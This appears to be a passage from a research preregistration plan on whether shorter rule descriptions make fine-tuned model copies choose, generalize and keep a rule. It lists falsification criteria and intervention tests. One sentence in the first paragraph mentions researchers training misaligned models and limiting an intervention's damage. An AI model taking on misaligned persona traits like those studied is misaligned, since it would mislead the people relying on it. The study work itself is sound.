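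Preregistration would mean publishing the rules, the prompt search, the distance steps, the number of runs and the analysis before fine-tuning starts. Most importantly, the researchers should also publish the measured lengths by then, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Nadaf saved the persona subspace to disk before training any misaligned model and set a limit on how much of the narrow skill the intervention could destroy. Nadaf reports that the intervention far exceeded this limit.

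### Results that would count against the hypothesis

These criteria apply only if the measured lengths cross as planned. The selection claim would fail if the two copies chose any given rule about equally often. Researchers could, for example, commit in advance to rejecting the claim if the 95% confidence interval for E lies entirely below 0.10. A negative E, with each copy preferring the rule that is long for it, would be even stronger evidence against the claim. A split in which some copies learned "both" and others learned "either" would also count against it, since those rules are longer than the short one.

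The reach claim would fail if both rules lost accuracy equally fast as the tests moved away from the training data. It would also fail if the short rule's advantage disappeared once researchers compared cases with equally similar activations, because similarity would then be enough to explain the advantage. The persistence claim would fail if the short rule took no more contrary examples to dislodge than the long one. A large E with equal reach would mean that length affects which rule a model learns but not how consistently the model applies it.

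The interventions could refute the causal part of the hypothesis even if every comparison between copies came out as predicted. Suppose that teaching the model copy the word "tarn" cut the tarn rule from 64 bits to 32 but did not change the copy's choices. Length would then be a sign of some other difference between the copies, and shortening a constraint would not make it generalize better. The same would follow if the control documents, which apply "tarn" to random parcels, changed the copy's choices as much as the documents that teach the word's meaning.
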